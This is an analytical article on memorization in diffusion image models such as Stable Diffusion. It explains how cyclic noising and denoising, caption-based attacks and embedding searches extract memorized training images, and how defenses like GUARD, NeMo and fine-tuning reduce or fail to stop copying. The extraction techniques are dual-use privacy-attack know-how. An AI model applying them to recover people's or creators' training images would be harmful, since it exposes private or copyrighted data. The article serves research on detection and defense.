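SIDE and MGE change the model's predictions to steer it toward training images. In *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (June 2026), Rishabh Sharma and Stefano Martiniani use the model's predictions unchanged. They add noise to a picture, have the model remove it, and repeat this on the result up to 10,000 times, without a prompt. A picture that stops changing is a candidate for a memorized training image.

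The idea comes from the physics of disordered solids. Shearing such a solid back and forth rearranges its parts a little in each cycle, until they reach an arrangement that the next cycle doesn't change. Weak shearing leaves the solid in a less stable arrangement. Stronger shearing disrupts that arrangement, so the solid can settle only in more stable ones.

### One cycle, and why a plateau matters

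In Stable Diffusion v1.4, the cycles work on the compressed grid of numbers, z. The starting grid can encode an ordinary photograph or a generated one, or it can be pure noise. Cycle n mixes the previous result, zₙ₋₁, with fresh noise using the same formula as in training, then fully denoises the mixture to give zₙ. The noise level γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the denoising schedule that each cycle covers. Sharma and Martiniani used a 50-step schedule, so at γ = 0.86 each cycle takes 43 denoising steps.

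Little of the old picture survives at that level. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry* (Verma, Dileep and colleagues, 2026) gives the noise schedule for this model. Under that schedule, the weight √aₜ on the old picture is about 0.65 at γ = 0.4 and 0.15 at γ = 0.86. It is still about 0.07 at γ = 1, so no cycle starts from pure noise.

After each cycle, the program compares the new grid with the previous one by cosine similarity:

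cos(zₙ, zₙ₋₁) = ⟨zₙ, zₙ₋₁⟩ / (‖zₙ‖ · ‖zₙ₋₁‖)

Each cycle uses new noise, so an ordinary picture should drift. A plateau near 1 that lasts for hundreds of cycles means the model keeps rebuilding the same picture from different noise. The 2023 attack relied on a similar sign, a picture that recurs across seeds, but searched one caption at a time.

Verma and colleagues work out why a memorized picture would hold. They take an ideal denoiser that has memorized its whole training set. If q = (1 − aₜ)/aₜ is the noise variance relative to the picture and dᵢⱼ is the distance between training images i and j, a cycle that starts at image i ends there with

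probability ≥ 1 − ½ · Σⱼ exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 8q), summed over all other training images j

The denoiser returns the wrong image only if the noise makes the picture look more like that image than the right one. This is unlikely when the two images are far apart, but becomes more likely with more noise. The bound covers only whether a trajectory (the series of pictures from one starting point) stays at an image, not how it reaches one.

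An earlier experiment on trained networks fits this account. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, added a little noise to a face photograph, denoised it, and did the same to the result. A model trained on ten photographs returned to nearly the same picture both times. The two results differed substantially more for a model trained on 100,000 photographs.

### From blank frames to furnished rooms

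What the trajectories settle into depends on γ.

| Noise level γ | What appears in Stable Diffusion v1.4 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.4 | Nearly blank frames, saturated patterns and simple shapes |
| Moderate | Logos, placeholders for missing photos and other website graphics |
| About 0.7 to 0.86 | Product photographs and room scenes |
| 1.0 | Nearly unrelated pictures from one cycle to the next |

Noise at low levels is too weak to rearrange the picture, and the model keeps reworking small details until the picture contains little else. Occasionally the result is a pattern of stripes that moves across the frame and returns to its starting position after a fixed number of cycles. These states have very high similarity but are not memorized images, so an attacker has to inspect the pictures as well as the similarity plateaus.

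The logos and placeholders usually become unstable at higher levels, where the product photographs and rooms are still stable. But a high level does not guarantee a plateau. One trajectory at γ = 0.74 never settled on an image. It passed through a mix of scenes and portraits, then a long series of different sofas, then catalog products.

The clearest example is a run of 10,000 cycles at γ = 0.86 that began with one photograph from ImageNet, a standard image collection. The image changed constantly for a time, then settled into a room with a yellow chair for more than 2,000 cycles. It then changed to a room with a white couch and paintings on a gray wall, which lasted about as long, disappeared, and then reappeared.

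The artwork on the walls kept changing while the furniture stayed in place, so both rooms are template images that web shops use to display many different prints. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* had already identified the same two scenes among the most heavily copied outputs of v1.4 and matched them to duplicated images in LAION. Cycling therefore led to confirmed training material without using a caption or a training image.

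Sharma and Martiniani also tried a public CIFAR-10 model that takes no text input. At γ = 0.39, one run settled on an image of a car that Carlini and colleagues had extracted in 2023, then switched to its mirror image, probably because training had included flipped copies. All 50 starting pictures were CIFAR-10 training images, so the experiment is weaker evidence that the method works without training data. The Stable Diffusion runs don't have this problem, and those that started from noise reached the same images as those that started from photographs.

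### Plateaus that match no training image

A plateau can also hold a picture that is not in the training set but is harder to dismiss than a blank frame. Verma and colleagues repeatedly noised and denoised images with models trained on 8,192 CIFAR-10 images, and counted the trajectories that settled without matching any single training image. At γ = 0.05, the share was 51 percent early in training, 16 percent later, and 1 percent once the model had clearly begun to memorize. Some of the unmatched pictures from the middle stage contained recognizable objects.

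A candidate therefore still needs an outside check. Sharma and Martiniani checked Stable Diffusion candidates with reverse image search, which *MemBench* (2024) had used to trace copied pictures of shirts and rugs to products on sale. They list web matches for twelve images: the two rooms, four bags, and six logos, placeholders or similar graphics.

A match found on the web is less direct evidence than a match in LAION, and the researchers report no distances to show how close the copies are. There is little doubt that a placeholder image found on many web pages was in the training data. For an image of a particular backpack, the researchers could have settled the question by searching LAION's public data.

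### Removing the prompt

Cycling can also test an image that someone already suspects is memorized. Sharma and Martiniani ran the cycles with a prompt at γ = 0.78 until the picture settled, then removed the prompt and continued for another 1,000 cycles. They used five seeds for each of six prompts. Five prompts came from earlier lists of memorized images, and the sixth, "Abbey Road album cover", was their own guess.

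| Prompt | Known memorized image | Runs still fixed after 1,000 cycles without the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ann Graham Lotz | Yes | 4 of 5 |
| Headline about Prince and Warner Brothers | Yes | 4 of 5 |
| Headline about a lawsuit by Aretha Franklin | Yes | 1 of 5 |
| Headline about Netflix subscribers | Yes | 0 of 5 |
| Headline about the footballer Freddy Adu | Yes | 0 of 5 |
| Abbey Road album cover | No | 0 of 5 |

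The Lotz result shows that Stable Diffusion can preserve a memorized portrait through repeated noising and denoising without its caption. López Amado and colleagues found related evidence with a different test. They hid a quarter of each known memorized image and had the model fill in the missing part without a prompt. The model did this accurately for some images, but they describe memorization without a caption as rare.

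The Abbey Road prompt produced a recognizable zebra crossing but never the actual album cover. The picture varied slightly from cycle to cycle even with the prompt, and it degraded within a few cycles after the prompt was removed.

An image that survives repeated noising and denoising without its prompt is probably memorized, but this test misses some memorized images. The Netflix and Adu images are memorized, yet neither survived in any run, presumably because their stability depended on the caption.

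Sharma and Martiniani instead emphasize how long each picture lasts, and report that more strongly memorized pictures last longer. The Abbey Road picture, the only comparison among the six prompts, did fade fastest, but that would happen by chance one time in six. They also chose this prompt because it settled readily, and they give no removal results for "Mona Lisa", the other guessed prompt that settled readily. A convincing test would need dozens of prompts that produce stable pictures without a memorized original.

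### Does cycling find images that ordinary sampling misses?

Sharma and Martiniani argue that ordinary sampling may substantially underestimate memorization, because it rarely reaches some of the stable images. A result in Kang, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Data with Chains of Forward-Backward Diffusion Steps*, gives a reason for caution. Let P(x) be the probability that ordinary sampling produces picture x, and U(x′ | x) the probability that one cycle turns x into x′. For a model that has learned its distribution exactly,

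U(x′ | x) · P(x) = U(x | x′) · P(x′)

If cycling can also get from any picture to any other, then in the long run each picture makes up exactly the same share of the cycles as it does of ordinary samples. So the longer cycling stays at a picture on each visit, the less often it must reach that picture. If an image makes up one in a million ordinary samples and cycling stays at it for 2,000 cycles at a time, cycling would reach it only about once every two billion cycles.

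Real models are not exact, and small errors add up over thousands of cycles. The blank frames at low γ are a sign of this, since an exact model would not steadily turn ordinary pictures into ones it rarely generates. Kang and colleagues saw a similar decline in text, where long chains ended in nonsense. Such errors could also push trajectories toward memorized images more often than the equation allows, which would help an attacker.

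Verma and colleagues found evidence that this happens in small models. They trained a model on 4,096 face photographs and stopped when about 0.1 percent of its ordinary outputs were copies. After 500 cycles at γ = 0.10, more than 30 percent of the trajectories were on a copied training image. At an earlier stage of training, when ordinary samples contained no copies, cycling at γ = 0.05 raised the share to 9.8 percent.

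Part of the gain comes from extra computation. If each cycle used all 100 denoising steps, 500 cycles required as much computation as 100 ordinary 500-step samples, which would include at least one copy about 10 percent of the time. The advantage at equal compute would then be roughly threefold instead of 300-fold. This advantage is also measured in trajectories, many of which may end at the same few photographs.

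No such comparison exists for unprompted Stable Diffusion. A trajectory of 10,000 cycles at γ = 0.86 takes as many network evaluations as generating 8,600 ordinary pictures. Generating that many pictures with an empty prompt would show whether the two rooms also appear without repeated noising and denoising. The runs at γ = 1 are close to this experiment, but Sharma and Martiniani do not report how many copies they contained.

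### Requirements, cost and coverage

Cyclic denoising needs no captions or training images, unlike the 2023 attack, and no gradients or extra training, unlike the main versions of SIDE and MGE. It does require more than black-box access, because the attacker must be able to add a chosen amount of noise to a picture and start denoising from that point. The method is most useful for a model that anyone can download but whose developer keeps the training data private, since caption-based attacks then have no training captions to start from.

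Sharma and Martiniani's experiments took less than 1,000 GPU-hours in total, compared with a rough estimate of 48,600 for the 2023 attack. But for someone who has the captions, Webster's method takes much less computation. Ten trajectories of 10,000 noising and denoising cycles at γ = 0.86 take 4.3 million network evaluations, about twice as many as Webster's whole search, which confirmed 153 copies.

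Sharma and Martiniani give no total for the images they recovered. They describe the published examples as a selection and say they have not measured what fraction of the memorized images a set of runs would find. For Stable Diffusion, they used 30 starting points at each noise level, ten of each kind. More starting points might add relatively few new images, because many trajectories led to the same few scenes, especially the two rooms.

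The researchers describe recovering logos, placeholders and shop templates without a prompt. These appear on enormous numbers of web pages, which could explain why a model produces them even without a caption. Photographs of people made up 58 percent of the images extracted in 2023, but they are not among the kinds of image that unprompted cycling recovered. The Lotz portrait persisted through the cycles once a prompt had produced it, but the researchers report no unprompted run that found it. Comparing the results of long runs from many random starts with the images extracted in 2023 would show how many of the known memorized images this search can find.

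## What the extracted prompts revealed about causes and defenses

Most of what researchers know about why Stable Diffusion copies training images, and how to prevent it, comes from prompts that the 2023 attacks found. Researchers typically test on the 500 prompts that Webster released. According to *Finding DoRI*, Stable Diffusion v1.4 is the only model with a comprehensive public set of memorized prompts, so nearly all the evidence on causes and defenses concerns one model from 2022.

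The 500 prompts on the list vary in how reliably and how closely they reproduce training images. Kim and No note that Webster labeled only 345 of them by type of copy, and only 86 of those as exact. Some prompts copy an image only from particular seeds, and others produce badly degraded images. *You Don't Need All That Attention* kept only prompts with an SSCD similarity above 0.7 on Stable Diffusion v1.4, which left 72 exact and 143 template prompts. On Stable Diffusion 3, 39 of the 500 passed a cutoff of 0.3. Including the weak prompts makes a defense look better than it is, because they lower the average similarity before any defense is applied. On v1.4, that average is 0.524 over all 500 prompts but 0.875 over the 72 exact ones.

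Webster also found the prompts using scores computed after one denoising step. The list therefore over-represents captions that reproduce the training image immediately, and it probably includes few captions that reproduce it from only a small share of seeds. This gives an advantage to detectors and explanations that rely on the first step when they are tested on this list.

### How hard the prompt pushes

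An ordinary prompt leaves the seed a lot of influence. If the seed stays the same and the prompt changes, the pictures often keep a similar layout and similar colors. With a memorized prompt, the seed hardly matters. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, inferred that such a prompt must push the model's prediction unusually far, and they measured the push:

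d = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖f(xₜ, p) − f(xₜ, ∅)‖

This score is the average gap between the noise predicted with and without the prompt, over the T steps measured. A high score suggests memorization. The bright-ending detector adds a mask to this score.

They compared Webster's 500 prompts with 2,000 prompts they assumed were not memorized, including captions, user prompts and random strings. With one image and one denoising step, which took 0.2 seconds, the score had an AUC of 0.960 and caught 76 percent of the memorized prompts at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Over ten steps, it caught 94 percent.

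The tiled distance from the 2023 attack did much worse, with an AUC of 0.681 from 32 finished images per prompt. But the original attack used 500 images, and the tiled distance tends to miss the many templates on Webster's list. Replacing it with SSCD raised the AUC to 0.940 and took 79 seconds per prompt.

The new score needs the network's noise predictions, so a developer can use it but an outsider with black-box access cannot. The comparison prompts also made the task fairly easy. On everyday product phrases, the masked version of the score did little better than guessing.

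Wen and colleagues also used the score to find the words responsible. They calculated how much a small change in each token's embedding would change the score. Changing the two most influential tokens often stopped the copying, while much larger changes to the rest of the prompt did not. Some of these trigger tokens were symbols or seemingly trivial words that a person would be unlikely to guess. Midjourney ran into the difficulty of guessing when it blocked prompts containing "Afghan" to keep its model from imitating a famous photograph of an Afghan girl, but users could still get the image without that word.

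### From the first step to a finished copy

Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), a different team from Kim and No, explain in *How Diffusion Models Memorize* how a strong push produces a copy of a training image. They track the network's estimate of the clean picture, x̂, through the denoising steps, with and without the prompt.

1. At the first step, the input is static. With a memorized caption, the estimate x̂(p) is already close to the training image x*. Without a caption, the estimate x̂(∅) is close to μ, the average of all the training images.
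2. Classifier-free guidance combines the two estimates into g · x* + (1 − g) · μ, which equals μ + g · (x* − μ). The guidance scale g is usually 7.5 in these experiments, so the result exaggerates whatever distinguishes the training image from the average.
3. This exaggerated estimate shapes the next noisy picture. The network works from the same noisy picture when it predicts without the prompt, so its unprompted estimates also start to move toward the training image.
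4. After the last step, the error in the finished picture is (x̂(p) − x*) + (g − 1) · (x̂(p) − x̂(∅)). If both estimates are close enough to x*, the picture is a copy.

The first step depends on how well the model has learned that caption and image. Let L be the model's average loss on the pair at the highest noise level, T. If the input is a noised version of the training image, the chance that the estimate misses x* by more than r is at most

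((1 − a_T) / a_T) · L / r²

and nearly the same bound holds for pure static when a_T is small. In Stable Diffusion, the first factor is roughly 200, so the loss has to be tiny before the bound guarantees anything.

Kim and colleagues tested the account on 446 of Webster's prompts, generating 20 images for each. They counted 135 as memorized because at least one image for each had an SSCD similarity above 0.7 to the paired training image. For these prompts, the first estimate was closer to the training image, and the typical error fell sharply over the next few steps, whereas it rose for the other 311.

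To check the third step of the account, they updated the same noisy picture once with the prompt and once without it, then compared the next unprompted estimates. The prompt tended to have a larger effect in runs that ended in closer copies. This is good evidence that the prompt influences even the predictions made without it. The comparison is also stricter than one with random strings, because all the prompts came from the same list and some of the 311 probably produce templates.

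The account explains why Wen and colleagues' score works. At any step, the difference between the two noise predictions is a rescaled version of the difference between the two picture estimates. The score could mislead because this gap is small when neither estimate resembles the training image and again once both do. In the experiment, the gap peaked early and then shrank for both groups of prompts, which is a reason to measure it in the first steps.

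Guidance strengthens copying that already happens without it. *You Don't Need All That Attention* reports that the average similarity to the training image was still 0.571 at a guidance scale of 1, which turns guidance off. Guidance also doesn't explain why the model learned some captions much better than others. The best-supported reason is still that the training data contained many copies of an image with the same caption.

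### What the padding carries

Kim and No studied how the prompt's influence reaches the network. Stable Diffusion v1.4 pads short prompts with repeated end markers, and they found that erasing this padding changes the output almost completely. In other experiments, they changed different parts of the encoded prompt and compared each result with the original output.

| Change to the encoded prompt | SSCD similarity to the original output |
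|---|---|
| End marker erased, words and padding kept | 0.95 |
| Padding replaced with copies of the end marker | 0.85 |
| Words and end marker replaced with averaged padding | 0.50 |
| Words and padding replaced with copies of the end marker | 0.49 |
| End marker and padding erased, words kept | 0.04 |

The word embeddings alone are almost useless for retrieving the picture. This is compatible with the evidence on trigger tokens because the two findings concern different stages. Changing a trigger word before encoding changes the summary of the prompt in the end marker and all its near-copies in the padding, while erasing the word's own embedding after encoding leaves that summary intact.

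Kim and No add that every memorized prompt reported before their study had fewer than 40 tokens, which leaves more than 30 positions for padding. Many ordinary captions are just as short, so length does little to explain why the model memorized these particular images.

### Changing the prompt or its embedding

The simplest defense inserts random tokens into the prompt. Wen and colleagues instead adjust the prompt's embedding before generation, making at most ten small corrections at the first step to lower their detector's score. They stop early to keep the embedding close to its original meaning. This took up to six seconds in their setup and needs extra memory, so a service could apply it only to prompts that the detector flags.

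Kim and No's defense replaces the padding with exclamation marks and erases the one remaining end marker, without requiring detection or a search. On their 458 exact-copy prompts, the average similarity to the original output fell to 0.08. Erasing 70 percent of the ordinary padding instead gave 0.10. On 1,500 prompts that were not memorized, the exclamation-mark method lowered the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture fits its prompt, only from 0.35 to 0.34. The running time hardly changed.

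One study measured a similarity of 0.51 for Wen and colleagues' defense, while *You Don't Need All That Attention* reports 0.115 for the same method on exact copies. The prompts and reference images differed, but the defense's strength setting probably matters more. The second study allowed the CLIP score to fall by up to 15 percent from a reference value and reported the setting with the least copying. At the setting that best preserved the CLIP score, the defense reduced similarity only to 0.333.

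### Turning down attention

*You Don't Need All That Attention* also introduces a defense called GUARD, which acts on cross-attention during generation. An earlier method always blocked attention to the end marker and padding. That method suits exact copies on Stable Diffusion v1.4, where the end marker receives far more attention than usual. In a template example from v2.0, the end marker received less attention than usual in the early steps, and other tokens stood out.

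GUARD therefore looks for unusual tokens in each prompt. It records the largest attention weight that each token receives anywhere in the picture, and flags tokens whose value is far above the average. It then makes a second prediction, f⁺, with attention to those tokens turned down, and combines the predictions:

predicted noise = f(xₜ, ∅) + s · (f⁺(xₜ, p) − f(xₜ, ∅)) − r · (f(xₜ, p) − f(xₜ, ∅))

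The number s sets the pull toward the altered prediction, and r sets the push away from the ordinary one. The program repeats the search for unusual tokens at every step.

The next table compares defenses on v1.4, each with the setting that gave the least copying. The similarities are to the training image.

| Defense | SSCD, exact copies | CLIP score, exact copies | SSCD, templates | Seconds per example |
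|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875 | 0.346 | 0.776 | 7.6 |
| Random tokens | 0.328 | 0.263 | 0.617 | 7.6 |
| Wen and colleagues' adjusted embedding | 0.115 | 0.267 | 0.545 | 9.2 |
| Adjusted starting noise | 0.191 | 0.256 | 0.479 | 12.1 |
| GUARD | 0.079 | 0.266 | 0.517 | 11.0 |

GUARD is the strongest of these defenses against exact copies, but its pictures fit their prompts noticeably less well. The drop in CLIP score from 0.346 overstates the harm, because a memorized picture fits its own caption unusually well. Ordinary v1.4 outputs score about 0.299, and GUARD's outputs score 11 percent lower than that. With the setting that best preserved the CLIP score, GUARD matched 0.299, but similarity rose to 0.206 for exact copies and 0.667 for templates.

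FID improved from 243 to 158 with the GUARD defense. FID also penalizes a lack of variety, and without a defense these prompts keep producing the same few images, so the improvement isn't strong evidence of better pictures.

On the template prompts for Stable Diffusion v2.0, GUARD lowered similarity from 0.735 to 0.193, a much larger drop than on the template prompts for v1.4. On the 39 prompts for Stable Diffusion 3, similarity fell from 0.337 to 0.168, but few of the images generated without GUARD were likely to be clear copies.

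### Neurons that trigger a copy

Anyone who downloads a model can switch off a defense that runs only during generation, but a change to the weights is harder to undo. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) looked for individual neurons responsible for memorized images in Stable Diffusion v1.4. They searched the value layers of cross-attention, which carry information from the text into the image.

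The NeMo method first records each neuron's normal activity on prompts that are not memorized. For a memorized prompt, it switches off neurons whose activity is at least five standard deviations from normal. It lowers that cutoff and adds other highly active neurons until the first denoising step no longer looks similar across seeds. It then switches neurons back on, first by layer and then one at a time, and leaves off only those that would restore the similarity.

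Hintersdorf and colleagues found that a few neurons, and in many cases only one, triggered a given training image. Switching them off stopped most of the copying and made the outputs more varied. The researchers wrote that these neurons set off the copying, which other parts of the network then carry out.

*Finding DoRI* (2026) tested whether the images were gone. All five NeMo researchers, including Hintersdorf and Struppek, worked on it. The team applied NeMo to v1.4 and, separately, Wanda, a method that removes individual weights from other layers. Both worked well against the original captions. The team then searched for other text embeddings that would bring the images back, without requiring the embeddings to correspond to words. They recovered nearly every image after NeMo and most after Wanda.

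The search uses the training image as its target, so it is open to the same objection as the inversion methods that the 2023 definition of extraction excludes. The researchers therefore ran the same search on images that were not memorized, and it reproduced almost none of them. Forcing the model to reproduce an arbitrary picture took at least ten times as many search steps. These results are convincing evidence that the memorized images were still in the weights, but the search can't discover unknown memorized images.

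Other tests also counted against the idea that each image is stored in its own small part of the network. Searches from 100 random starting points all recovered the same image, through embeddings that remained far apart. These embeddings activated the network about as differently as prompts for 100 different images did. NeMo and Wanda selected weights in different layers, and each could select different weights for the same image depending on the embedding that produced it.

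The two papers' findings are largely compatible, despite their titles. The first found that pruning can stop one caption from producing a memorized image, and the second found many other ways to trigger the same image. Even with heavier pruning, NeMo remained vulnerable, and Wanda removed the images only after cutting ten times as many weights, which badly damaged the model's output.

*Finding DoRI* proposes fine-tuning the whole model. The method repeatedly searches for embeddings that reproduce a memorized image, then trains the model to generate similar images from them that are not copies. The training also includes ordinary captioned images to preserve quality. After five passes, the search could recover only one heavily duplicated image from v1.4, and FID improved slightly, from 14.44 to 13.61. Restricting the changes to LoRA weights did not work. The final test used the same kind of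 search as the training, so a different kind might still recover memorized images.

### Weight defenses without a list of memorized images

The fine-tuning remedy requires knowing which images to remove. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*, consider a case where only the original trainer knows this. People share many LoRA add-ons for Stable Diffusion without the images used to train them, and these add-ons can contain memorized images of their own.

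Their filter splits the weight change in each layer into separate components, each with an input direction u and an output direction v. It scores a component by how much of both directions lies within the main directions of the original model's weights:

score = ‖P(u)‖² · ‖Q(v)‖²

P and Q project a direction onto those main directions. The filter removes or shrinks low-scoring components, on the theory that a general style reuses directions the model already has, while a memorized picture needs new ones. To test this, the researchers trained add-ons with 50 images repeated 50 times each. Copying fell to the level of the original model when they kept only the high-scoring components, but persisted when they kept only the low-scoring ones.

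In the main comparison, the version that shrinks components lowered average similarity from 0.93 to 0.52 for a Stable Diffusion 1.5 add-on trained on celebrity photographs. The scores for picture quality and fit to the prompt both rose. On SDXL, similarity fell only from 0.84 to 0.68. A good deal of copying remains at these averages, but the method needs no prompts, training data or further training.

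Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unconsciously Forget*, prune the newer model FLUX without a list of memorized images. They train a mask to switch off as much of the network as possible while keeping its output on 256 neutral prompts nearly unchanged. At medium strength, the share of celebrity pictures in which GPT-4o detected the protected content fell from 43.2 percent for FLUX schnell to 17.4 percent, while FID on ordinary prompts rose only from 32.0 to 32.4. At the strongest setting, detection fell to 5.3 percent, but FID worsened to 38.9.

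These percentages are weak evidence about extraction because the test counts a new portrait of a famous actor as a failure even if it resembles no training photograph, and could pass an exact copy of an unknown person's photograph. The method also assumes that a small part of the network is responsible for the unwanted content, which did not hold for memorized images in Stable Diffusion.

### Which defenses would have stopped the 2023 attack

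Whether defenses applied during image generation work depends on who runs the model. If Stable Diffusion had been available only through an online service, changing the padding, the embedding or the attention would have removed most exact copies before an attacker saw them. The service could also refuse prompts that score as memorized, though an attacker could infer from each refusal that the caption was worth investigating. Carlini and colleagues ran a model that anyone could download, so they could have left these defenses out.

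NeMo and Wanda would have protected even the downloaded model against most of the original attack, which used training captions. In *Finding DoRI*, about 20 percent of the exact-copy images still appeared in at least one of ten outputs from their own captions after NeMo, and none did after Wanda. The search that brought the rest back needs the training image, so it would not have helped an attacker looking for unknown pictures. The pictures remained in the model after both methods, and only the full fine-tuning, or deduplication before training, reduces what the model has memorized.

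A defense can also defeat the 2023 filter without stopping every copy. If a defense cut a caption's copy rate to one in 200, the filter would almost never flag it, although most batches of 500 images would still contain a copy. The published tests could also miss the remaining copies. GUARD's test on exact copies used four images for each of 72 prompts, and at that rate those images would include only one or two copies, too few to change the average noticeably. A developer could check for remaining copies by generating 500 images per caption with the defense on and comparing each one with the training image.
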